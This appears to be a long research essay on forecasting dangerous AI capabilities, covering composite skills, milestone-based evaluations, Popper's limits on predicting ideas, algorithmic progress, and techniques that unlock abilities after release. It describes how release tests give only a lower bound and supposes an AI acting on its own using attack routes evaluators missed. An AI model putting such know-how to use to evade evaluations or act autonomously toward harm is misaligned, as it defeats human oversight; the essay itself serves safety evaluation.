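Researchers saw a similar pattern in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. They trained the models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, but left out small blue triangles. Classifiers judged whether each generated picture had the right shape, colour and size. Multiplying the three probabilities gave a score for small blue triangles that stayed low and then rose suddenly, while adding them gave a score that rose smoothly. The models had learned shape and size early but could not reliably change the colour until late in training,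 so anyone watching the three separate scores could have seen which skill was missing.

Okawa and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to large models. Their formula also assumes that the skills are independent. If one underlying improvement taught a model all ten skills together, the last column of the table would match the middle one, and the composite ability would appear no more suddenly than a single skill.

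### When a task runs in stages

In the formula above, a model either has a skill or lacks it, but more often a model can do something only some of the time. Suppose a task has eight stages and the model succeeds at each independently, with the same probability. Its success rate on the whole task is then that probability raised to the eighth power. Exact-match scoring follows the same arithmetic, with tokens in place of stages.

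| Success rate at each stage | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

If three successive models succeed at each stage 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, a tester who gives each model 20 attempts at the whole task will probably see no successes, but one who measures the stages will see a gain of ten percentage points per model. If that trend continues for three more models, the stage rate will be 90% and the whole task will succeed 43% of the time. A tester could compute this jump in advance from the stage rates, so it doesn't support premise 5, which says that no available observation would have helped.

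The stages of a task rarely improve together, and their average score can hide a weak stage that limits overall success. If a model succeeds 95% of the time at each of seven stages and 10% of the time at the eighth, it completes about 7% of attempts. Improving the weak stage to 90% raises overall success to 63%, although the average stage score rises only from 84% to 94%. A forecaster therefore needs a separate trend for each stage, especially the weakest.

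### Whether the parts combine

Both calculations assume that a model with all the parts can do the whole. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They suppose that understanding any passage of text requires $k$ skills, drawn at random from a very large set, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. They also assume that errors on these questions track the model's excess loss, the part of the loss above the floor set by the randomness of text. The argument then runs as follows:

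1. A model misunderstands a small share of passages, say 2%. A theorem about random graphs guarantees some level of competence on most single skills, wherever those errors fall.
2. A larger model has half the excess loss and misunderstands 1% of passages.
3. Someone joins the passages at random into pairs. A joined passage contains an error if either half does, so about 2% of joined passages contain one.
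4. Each joined passage requires $2k$ random skills, which can equally be seen as $k$ random pairs of skills. The theorem therefore gives the larger model the same guarantee for pairs that the smaller model had for single skills.

Under a typical scaling law, halving the excess loss takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text, or roughly a hundred times the computing power. Scaling up by the same factors again extends the guarantee to combinations of four skills. Arora and Goyal stress that these are lower bounds and that real progress could be faster. Ten thousand skills can form more than 400 trillion combinations of four, far too many for the training text to include all of them. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that never appeared in its training text.

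The guarantee gives forecasters a reason to expect new combined abilities, but they can't use it to predict when those abilities will appear. Nor can they use it to determine whether a particular dangerous combination will work, because it covers most combinations without identifying the exceptions. It also depends on skills being mixed at random, whereas the skills behind a specialised attack may seldom occur together in text. Arora and Goyal add that their theory can't predict how fast loss will fall within one subject area, such as science.

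Later experiments support the theory only in part. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues asked chatbots to write short texts that combined several randomly chosen language skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the team's probability calculations suggested that it was combining them in ways absent from its training data. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters learned two kinds of logical argument separately, then used both in one text with high accuracy, without having been trained on the two together.

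But separately learned skills can also fail to combine. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports such failures among six skills for manipulating strings of digits, all taught with the same training recipe. *Composition Collapse* (2026) describes two training recipes that left models with statistically indistinguishable knowledge of the component facts but very different abilities to chain them. For chains of the same length, changing the task's structure altered the failure rate by up to 66 percentage points.

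Larger models don't automatically close this gap. To answer "Who is the mother of this song's composer?", a model has to identify the composer and then the composer's mother. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models show stronger signs of working out the first step internally, while their performance on the second step hardly changes.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, looked for the same failure in mathematics. They broke 354 problems into intermediate steps and tested six models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models could solve every step they were tested on but not the whole problem in 33–48% of cases, depending on the model, even when given a plan and the answers to those steps. Removing problems with suspected grading errors reduced the range to 24–37%.

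These figures probably overstate how often combination fails. The team chose problems that one small model could solve in parts but not as a whole. It also counted a step as solved if a model got it right at least once in eight attempts, and it never tested the final step of combining the results. Some of the models may have lacked that skill. Forecasts should treat combining the results as a component with its own success rate.

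Further training can teach a model to combine skills it already has, sometimes abruptly. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for complete solutions, so a model that never produces one has nothing to learn from. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small models that had mastered every component skill could fail to improve for this reason. Adding a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills was enough for reinforcement learning to produce large gains.

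When models find some complete solutions, the skill can spread to harder cases. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on puzzles that involve making a target number from three or four others. Given 32 tries at each puzzle, the model then solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and about 40% of six-number puzzles.

Before reinforcement learning begins, Qu recommends measuring how well the model performs each component and how often it produces a complete solution over many attempts. Two models with equal component scores can have very different prospects, and the second measurement may show which one is about to improve. Outsiders who see only published scores would know neither figure, so for them this uncertainty may be at Grade 3 without reaching Grade 2.

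### Forecasting the whole from its milestones

Several teams have tried to estimate success at a long task from its parts. In the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024 for testing dangerous capabilities, testers divide a task into milestones and start the AI from each one in turn, as though it had completed everything before. They then multiply the success rates:

$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$

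Here $P(M_2 \mid M_1)$ is the chance of reaching the second milestone after reaching the first. The method can need far fewer attempts than testing the whole task. If a model succeeds 20% of the time at each of eight stages, it completes the whole task about once in 390,000 attempts. Fifty attempts at each stage, 400 in all, would usually be enough to estimate the whole-task success rate to within a factor of two or three.

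*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten harmless tasks that involved running code and solving logic or mathematics problems. It compared each estimate with the success rate in 100 full attempts. When a full attempt counted as successful only if it passed every milestone in the planned order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on just one task.

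When Højmark and colleagues counted any attempt that produced the right final answer as a success, the true success rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks. The estimates were consistently too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than estimates that are too high. The models were reaching the answer by routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. The researchers had chosen tasks with an unusually strict sequence, so they expect larger errors on complex real-world work.

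A second method did worse. A human expert chooses the first useful continuation from a ranked list, and the estimated chance of success falls the more the expert helps. The formula at least halves the estimate at each step, even if the expert accepts the model's first choice. After ten easy steps, the estimate can't exceed 1 in 1,024, even though the model might succeed almost every time without help.

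In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the scores of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 composites throughout training. One composite was putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. They predicted each composite's entire learning curve from the curves of other tasks that produced similar activity inside the network. On average, the predictions explained about 68–84% of the variation in each model's scores over time. When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the typical error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so the simple tasks lacked some of the information needed to predict the composites.

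This method can estimate the score on an untested task, but it doesn't yet forecast a new ability. It predicted the score at each point in training from the other tasks' scores at the same point. Finding tasks with similar internal activity also required examples that the model had answered correctly, which don't exist for an ability that no model has.

### Shared failures and repeated attempts

Multiplying the stage rates in the milestone method gives an exact result only if each rate comes from attempts that really passed all the earlier stages. Højmark and colleagues were able to start from the models' own successful attempts, but on a very hard task there may be none, so testers have to write the starting points themselves. Real attempts that get that far may be those in which the model had a good plan from the start, and a model with a good plan may do better than average at every later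 stage.

As with exact-match scores, the success rate for the whole task depends on how much the failures overlap. If eight stages each succeed 60% of the time, the whole task could succeed anywhere from 0% to 60% of the time. Partial scores from attempts at the whole task also leave its success rate uncertain. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 out of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. That average could come from a model that always stops at step 22, or from one that finishes more than two-thirds of its attempts and fails the rest at the first step. A later version AISI tested completed the whole chain in six of ten attempts.

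Repeated attempts can matter even more than overlapping failures. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate the risk from an agent that makes $B$ attempts at a chain of $k$ stages, each with a small success rate $p$. They count every try at a single stage as one attempt. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about $Bp^k$. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about $(Bp)^k/k!$ as long as $Bp$ is small. For four stages with a success rate of 1% each, the exact figures are roughly these:

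| Attempts | Agent starts again after each failure | Agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1.8% |
| 500 | 5 in a million | 74% |

A forecaster who knew the exact success rate at every stage could therefore still be wrong by a factor of more than 100,000 by misjudging how much progress a failure erases. This depends on the setting. Someone locked out after a wrong guess has to start again, while someone working on a private copy of a program can save each partial success.

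Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published test in which two Google models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is no more than 1%. The test results justify that confidence for up to 185 attempts if the agent starts again after each failure, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and that success at one stage doesn't make success at the next more likely.

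### Models with tools and with other models

Højmark and colleagues define an AI agent as a combination of a language model and scaffolding, the software that repeatedly prompts the model and lets it act on its surroundings. Adding a tool can fix a weak stage of a task without changing the model. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of seven stages and 5% of the time at the eighth, it finishes about 2% of attempts. A program that performs the eighth stage correctly 99% of the time would raise that to about 47%.

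Wang and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in a small trial on ten programming problems. Without help, 6.5% of attempts passed. A plan raised this to 41.2%, and a plan with ready-made, tested pieces of code raised it to 88.8%. A developer can run the same experiment by supplying each missing part in turn, even before a tool for it exists. This would show which single improvement would make the whole task feasible, but not when someone will build it.

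A second model helps only if it succeeds where the first one fails. Suppose two models each succeed 60% of the time at each of eight stages, and a checker can recognise a correct result from either. If their failures are independent, at least one model succeeds at each stage 84% of the time, and the pair completes all eight stages in 25% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for one model alone.

There is some evidence that models' failures overlap heavily. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs of models from the GPT-5 period on a hard mathematics benchmark. Together they solved 165 of 290 problems. Epoch had sorted the runs into groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by more than one group. The scores are long out of date, but the overlap is a reason not to assume that models from different companies have complementary skills.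 Models trained for different purposes might overlap less.

### Which combinations to test

A forecaster can calculate how strong a composite ability will be only after thinking of that ability. The nine dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues form 502 combinations of two or more, which a large developer could perhaps examine one by one. Narrower skills form far more combinations. The number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps (*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, 2025). With ten possible skills at each of eight steps, there are 100 million sequences.

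Most of these sequences would be useless, so evaluators work backwards from a harm to the abilities it requires. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two assumptions evaluators make when they use early abilities as a warning of later ones. The early abilities must be necessary for the dangerous one, and they must appear long enough before it for someone to notice and respond. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet rigorously justify either assumption.

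Liu and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the first. In 22 of the 76 cases they checked, a model passed a composite task before it passed at least one of the supposed components. An alarm that waited for every component would have gone off too late in those cases. In three of them, the model passed the composite task before both components, but all three involved the same component, finding a word's first letter, so the test for that component may have been poor.

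Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators with enough expertise might be able to list the routes that human attackers would find. They see no way at present to justify such a list for an AI system acting on its own, because it might use a route that no person has considered. If a route is missing from the list, a forecaster can't estimate its chance of success by measuring the success rate of each stage and multiplying them.

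## Whether future technical ideas can be predicted

Evaluators may leave a route to harm off their list because it depends on a technical idea that nobody has had yet. Popper argued that no scientific method can predict such ideas. If he was right, an ability that depends on one could satisfy premise 5, because nobody could tell from the observations available beforehand what the idea would be or when someone would have it.

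### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the view that laws or trends in history let people predict its course. He had Marxism especially in mind. His summary, which the essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* reprints, has three main steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
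2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought that everyone had to accept premise 1, even people who see ideas as by-products of material conditions. But premise 1 is a general claim about history. Anyone who relies on it expects new knowledge to keep arriving and changing things, so the argument can't rule out every forecast about new ideas.

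Popper called premise 2 the decisive step. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could predict tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. He gave a longer proof in a later book and credited the technique to a conversation with Alan Turing, or a letter from him, in about 1950.

Popper's argument excludes predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may affect the outcome. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, as economists do. A forecaster can therefore still predict how far a model's loss will fall if a developer adds computing power and keeps its methods the same. The argument would exclude a forecast of what AI will be able to do in ten years regardless of what researchers discover in the meantime.

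### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires already having the concept.

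This claim applies only to radically new concepts. MacIntyre argues that the flying machines in Jules Verne's novels are not a counterexample, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two. The concept of a flying machine was therefore new, but not radically new. He adds that he is concerned with predictions based on reasons, and that a storyteller's vision is not such a prediction.

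By this standard, some of the biggest advances in AI were not radically new. Reinforcement learning is decades older than language models, so a forecaster could have predicted, without inventing a new concept, that developers would use it to teach these models to reason. The forecaster still wouldn't have known whether it would work, how well or when, but MacIntyre's example doesn't show that those facts were unknowable.

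MacIntyre's second argument comes from mathematics. He imagines a program that predicts which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove within ten years. He says no such program can exist, even one that picks out only some of those formulas, because the logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide which formulas are provable. But Church's result rules out only a program that classifies every formula correctly, so a program that correctly names a few is still possible.

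### Knowing that an idea will come

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* criticises premise 2 as true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has any of it today. It doesn't follow that nobody can predict what people will come to know, because a successful prediction would not count as future knowledge under this definition.

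The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they will miss some exam questions because they can't know answers that they don't know. The professor is right about unknown answers but hasn't shown that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably keep shaping history, but as a reasonable conjecture from experience rather than the logical proof Popper claimed. Anyone who claims that a dangerous AI capability is impossible to forecast therefore has to show, case by case, that it depends on an idea nobody could have foreseen.

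A milder criticism is that people can know about an idea in outline without having it. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television and knew what it would do without understanding how to make a television set. Similarly, a mathematician who has seen Goldbach's conjecture hold for every even number tested may expect a proof one day without knowing any of its steps. The mathematician can also work out some consequences of a proof before anyone finds one, by assuming the conjecture is true.

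For safety planning, it is often enough to know what an advance will do. A developer that expects models to become able to work on one task for a week can prepare for week-long cyberattacks without knowing what method will make this possible. But some preparations depend on the method. For example, a government that monitors large data centres could detect the use of a method that needs one, but would miss a method that runs on a laptop.

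McDonough defends Popper's argument against theories that claim to predict history scientifically. In McDonough's restatement, the basic idea is that any prediction about human development might fail because of an advance that nobody could have foreseen at the time. This is a good reason not to be certain, but such predictions can still be right most of the time, and a forecaster who gives one an 80% chance has already allowed for failure.

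### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who follows Popper, would not accept the 80% either. In *The Unknowable Future*, Noah says Deutsch uses "prediction" for a conclusion that follows from a good explanation and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can yet know. The return of Halley's Comet in 2061 is a prediction because it follows from the theory of gravity. Deutsch holds that no good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will affect. Interviewed by Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, he rejects the doctrine that it is always rational to express beliefs as probabilities.

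Deutsch's claim goes further than Grade 4, under which forecasters can still give a calibrated probability. If Deutsch is right, they have no sound basis for one when an ability depends on a new idea.

But people who decline to forecast new ideas still make assumptions about them. Noah gives the example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that physicists had already discovered all the most important laws. Quantum mechanics and relativity followed within a few years. A developer that plans only for today's methods makes a similar assumption. It has to decide how much time and money to spend preparing for surprises, which depends on how likely it thinks they are.

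*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* sides with Popper in a dispute about AI forecasting. Max Daniel, then a scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that predicting AI is harder than predicting the climate but is the same kind of problem, because forecasters can extend laws and trends in both cases. The essay disagrees because AI forecasters rely on trends, which stop, rather than on physical laws that always hold, as climate scientists do. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet at age two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

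By this test, a scaling law is a trend despite its name, because researchers fit it to past models and have no guarantee that it will hold for the next one. The essay is right that such a curve can't support certainty. But forecasters can backtest similar curves to see how often they have failed. That record is evidence about the next curve, even if no one can fully explain why the curves hold. The evidence is weaker if the way researchers find new ideas changes.

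In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) rejects three other arguments that some social events are unpredictable in principle. He counts a rough forecast with some probability attached as a prediction, and notes that no one in his field expects to predict exactly what an organisation will do on a given day. He also counts forecasts made by simulation. In one well-known model, households that only mildly prefer neighbours like themselves end up in segregated areas. Nobody can deduce this pattern directly from the rules, but a computer can find it by running the model before a real neighbourhood changes.

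If a simulation of a research team were detailed enough to produce the team's next idea, whoever ran it would then have the idea, so simulation would not avoid Popper's problem with predicting the content of ideas. Simulation could still help with less specific predictions, such as how often teams of that kind make progress.

### Many small ideas or a few large ones

Forecasters who can't name the next idea may still be able to estimate how quickly ideas arrive and how much they help. Researchers often measure how much an idea helps by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the training compute, the gain is 10×. When progress is the product of many small, independent gains, it is fairly steady, so its past average rate is a good guide to the future. That average can be badly wrong over any short period if most progress comes from a few large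 ideas.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 103 transformers with 127 other models, mostly older types of network. They estimated that the switch to transformers gave a gain of about 7×, out of a total of about 20,000× from better algorithms over nine years. Because gains multiply, its share of the total has to be measured with logarithms:

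$\dfrac{\log 7}{\log 20{,}000} \approx 20\%$

One idea, the transformer, accounted for nearly two years of average progress. The researchers also found no clear slowdown after it appeared, which suggests that other ideas sustained the rate of progress.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, undid well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements raised compute efficiency by less than 2×. Together, the changes from an LSTM (the main type of language network before transformers) to a modern transformer raised it by 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so a forecaster who combines gains this way can greatly overestimate their total effect.

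The transformer's advantage also grew with scale, from 7.9× at one level of performance to 29× at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute used by notable models in 2023 and estimated a total gain over LSTMs of 3,360×.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, using logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
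| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other improvements combined | 2.6× | 12% |

On these figures, two ideas account for 88% of the progress. The team concludes that long periods of small refinements alternate with rare, large design changes.

Neither estimate of the transformer's share is secure. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60× rather than 7× to Ho's team, which would raise the share in that study from 20% to about 41%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that their own figure of 352× extrapolates from runs of at most $10^{18}$ operations to gains at up to $10^{23}$. If the advantage grows as compute raised to a power $g$, an error of 0.1 in $g$ changes the estimate by a factor of about 3 over that range. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the transformer's advantage.

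If some ideas help more at larger scales, researchers may not recognise an important idea even when they already have it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that its benefit may look modest in a small test, or that it may even make small models worse. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) may contain an example. Its small models did much worse when trained on the Pile, a varied collection of text, than on an older and much smaller collection, but Patel and Han expect the Pile to do better at larger scales.

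### Better data and reasoning models

Both estimates concern changes to models and how developers scale them, but developers also improve their data. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0× and newer designs 3.7×. The gain from data looks more like steady accumulation, since the data improved through larger scrapes of the web and better filtering. They caution that better data may matter less for large models, and that there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text by filtering it. The trend could therefore stop even if researchers keep working just as hard.

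These experiments cover only pretraining, and Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the company's gains came from training after pretraining. The shared base model would explain why GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss in Kaplan's figures.

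Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance by as much as 10 times more pretraining compute would have. At the average pace of 2.8× a year, which they take from Ho's team, that is more than two years of progress. It is less clear whether the shift counts as one idea. The first reasoning models may have depended on one breakthrough, but developers then made large further gains by using more computing power for reinforcement learning. Once people saw that this worked, they could expect further gains from it without foreseeing a new idea.

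### Estimating the rate and size of advances

Popper's argument is strongest for the content of a radically new idea, because nobody can write the idea down before someone has it. A forecaster who doesn't know which steps are missing also has little basis for predicting an exact date. For abilities that need such an idea, this part of the forecasting error is Grade 2. If one company already has the idea and keeps it secret, the error is only Grade 3 and affects everyone except that company.

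Researchers can estimate the overall rate of progress, but only roughly. Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and Epoch AI reports that published estimates of this reduction range from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its own best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Suppose a dangerous ability would need 100 times more compute than developers now have if they used today's methods, and their compute stays the same. Better methods and data would bring the ability within reach in about 6.6 years at 2× a year, two years at 10×, and 14 months at 50×.

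Agreement between estimates may not make them more reliable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that seem to agree that the compute needed for a given result halves every 6 to 8 months. It argues that they measure different things, because two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

A forecaster can also estimate how often large ideas arrive. If they arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of at least one in the next $t$ years is

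$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$

The two large ideas that Gundlach and colleagues identified came within an 11-year period, which gives a rate of $\lambda \approx 0.18$ per year and a 17% chance of another in any one year. With only two events, however, the data are compatible with any chance from about 2% to 48%.

Even a correctly calculated average gain can mislead. A total gain of 3,360× over 11 years averages about 2.1× a year, but without the transformer the gain would have been about 1.2× a year. A forecaster who used the average would therefore have overestimated progress in a period without a large new idea and underestimated it in a period with one.

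The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew as developers bought more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77× at 2017 levels of compute and 352× at 2023 levels, though the two figures are for slightly different versions of the transformer. The transformer itself may have been hard to foresee, but a forecaster who knew how its advantage grew with scale could have estimated much of the later gain from planned spending.

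The choice of baseline can also make progress look faster than it is. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with the same efficient design. The series seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so by that measure it doesn't improve. A high average rate of improvement over an old method is therefore no evidence that researchers will find a better method than today's.

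Past averages are least useful if the research process itself changes. Epoch AI describes models in which AI systems take over AI research, and progress keeps accelerating if the returns to research exceed a critical value but otherwise fizzles out. Estimates of the returns fall on both sides of that value. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also hold progress back. Whether progress accelerated or fizzled out, the rate at which human researchers found ideas between 2012 and 2023 would be a poor guide to it.

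Finally, Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods, such as training models to follow written instructions, make models more useful without making pretraining more efficient. Such a method could unlock a dangerous ability without changing the average, so forecasters would have to count these methods separately.

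## Techniques discovered after a model's release

An existing AI model can become more dangerous after its release if someone finds a better way to prompt it, equip it with tools or train it further. The model may then succeed at a task it failed in every earlier test. Forecasters who look only at the next training run will miss surprises of this kind.

### Measured ability as a maximum

A test score depends on the tester's methods as well as on the model. The tester chooses a set of techniques, such as prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and a budget of money, computing power and attempts. (AISI, for example, limits the number of tokens in its hacking tests.) The best result is

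$C(m;\, T, B) = \max\{\, s(m,t) : t \in T,\ \text{cost}(t) \le B \,\}$

where $m$ is the model as released, $T$ the set of techniques, $B$ the budget and $s(m,t)$ the model's success rate with technique $t$. Adding techniques or money can raise this maximum or leave it unchanged but can't lower it, because everything the tester could do before is still possible. If a new technique works worse than the old ones, an attacker can go on using the old ones.

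A score from the day of release can be too low because testers missed the best technique then known, because attackers later spend more than the testers did, or because someone later invents a better technique. Developers could correct for the first two by putting more effort into testing before release. Only the third could cause an error that no amount of effort before release would remove.

$C$ can fall only if someone removes access to techniques. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this, for example by blocking fine-tuning or limiting requests, but it can't do this for copies of the weights on other people's computers.

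### Whether a technique reveals an ability or creates it

When a fine-tuned model passes a test that the original failed, the training may have brought out an existing ability or taught the model a new one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate these cases using the original model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it could practically produce with a finite budget. A technique elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within this set more likely, and creates one if it adds behaviour to the set. They distinguish four situations, and each needs a different test before release.

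| The original model's behaviour | What a later technique does | How a tester could anticipate it |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds often | Makes success more reliable | Ordinary tests |
| Succeeds rarely | Makes rare successes common | Many attempts and a way to check them |
| Fails because success takes a series of unlikely steps | Preserves partial progress through search, feedback or tools | Start the model partway, or supply the missing tool |
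| Never succeeds | Adds new information | Testing the model alone is not enough |

Training can make a rare success common quite suddenly. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving far from the original model. Li and Liu show that the odds of a rare answer $a$ against a common answer $b$ then become

$\dfrac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \dfrac{p(a)}{p(b)}\, e^{(R_a - R_b)/\beta}$

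where $p$ is an answer's probability before training, $q$ its probability afterwards and $R$ its reward. Suppose the rare answer starts out 1,000 times less likely than the common one, and the model gives no others. If the exponent is 5, the rare answer makes up 13% of answers after training. At 7 it makes up 52%, and at 9 it makes up 89%. The ability may look new, but a tester who made 3,000 attempts on the original model would have had a 95% chance of seeing it.

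Whether a technique elicits an ability or creates it also depends on how many attempts a tester can run. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who can run 100,000 would probably see it succeed, but one who can run only 100 probably would not.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference in bits. Their quantity adds up how much worse the model predicts each new training example than the finished model would:

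$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L^{*})$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L^{*}$ is the finished model's average loss on test examples. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and end with 0.1. Model A reaches 0.1 after a single example, so its total is 1.9 bits. Model B improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its total is about 950 bits. Both models have the same loss before and after training, but model A needed very little training to improve.

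*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already had an ability, a few bits of information from one example could unlock a large part of its best performance, whereas teaching a new ability took orders of magnitude more. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. An attacker might therefore be able to unlock a hidden ability with very few resources.

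If the model already had the ability, the uncertainty about it was mechanism-reducible, because the right test would have found it. But a tester can calculate the number of bits only after training the model on the task, so someone has to think of the task first. Donoway and colleagues point out that a hidden ability can look exactly like a missing one in ordinary tests. An attack does the same harm whether the technique revealed the ability or created it, so a safety test has to allow for both.

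### Why a release test gives only a lower bound

The main statement of the argument is by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. With the role of released weights spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The harm that a model can do depends on the best technique any attacker has while the model is available.
2. Some of those techniques don't exist when the developer tests the model.
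3. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied, so the model stays available while techniques improve.
4. Therefore a test at release gives a lower bound on the harm that the model could do, but no upper bound.

The argument from later techniques would hold even if a tester had tried every possible input with today's methods, whereas the impossibility theorems for testing depend on rare inputs or undecidable questions. Barnett and Thiergart say that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance, and they regard this as a fundamental limit on any evaluation based on observed behaviour. A model may also gain a missing skill from information in its prompt, so failing one part of a dangerous task doesn't show that it can't do the whole task.

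Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. If the weights are public, attackers have nearly the same advantages. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to draw out.

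The argument shows that a model's test score is a lower bound on its capabilities, but not that later gains are impossible to forecast. If new techniques usually added a small or regular amount, a developer could add a margin to the score and be right most of the time. Popper's argument may rule out describing those techniques in advance, but not estimating how much they will add. The usefulness of such an estimate depends on how large and how regular past gains have been.

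### How much later techniques have added

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses the improvement from a technique as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to improve the model as much without the technique. For example, researchers gave a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters a verifier, a second model that rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem. With the verifier, the smaller model outscored a 175-billion-parameter version that had no verifier and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The verifier's compute-equivalent gain was therefore more than 26×.

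| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts and mathematics | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26× on mathematics | about 0.05% | 200× |
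| Agent that searches through possible actions | over 10× on programming | none | about 80× |

Most of the techniques reviewed had gains of more than 5×. Anthropic's earlier buffer was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up, so one technique in the table could have used it up. Many people who could never afford to train a frontier model can afford the extra training.

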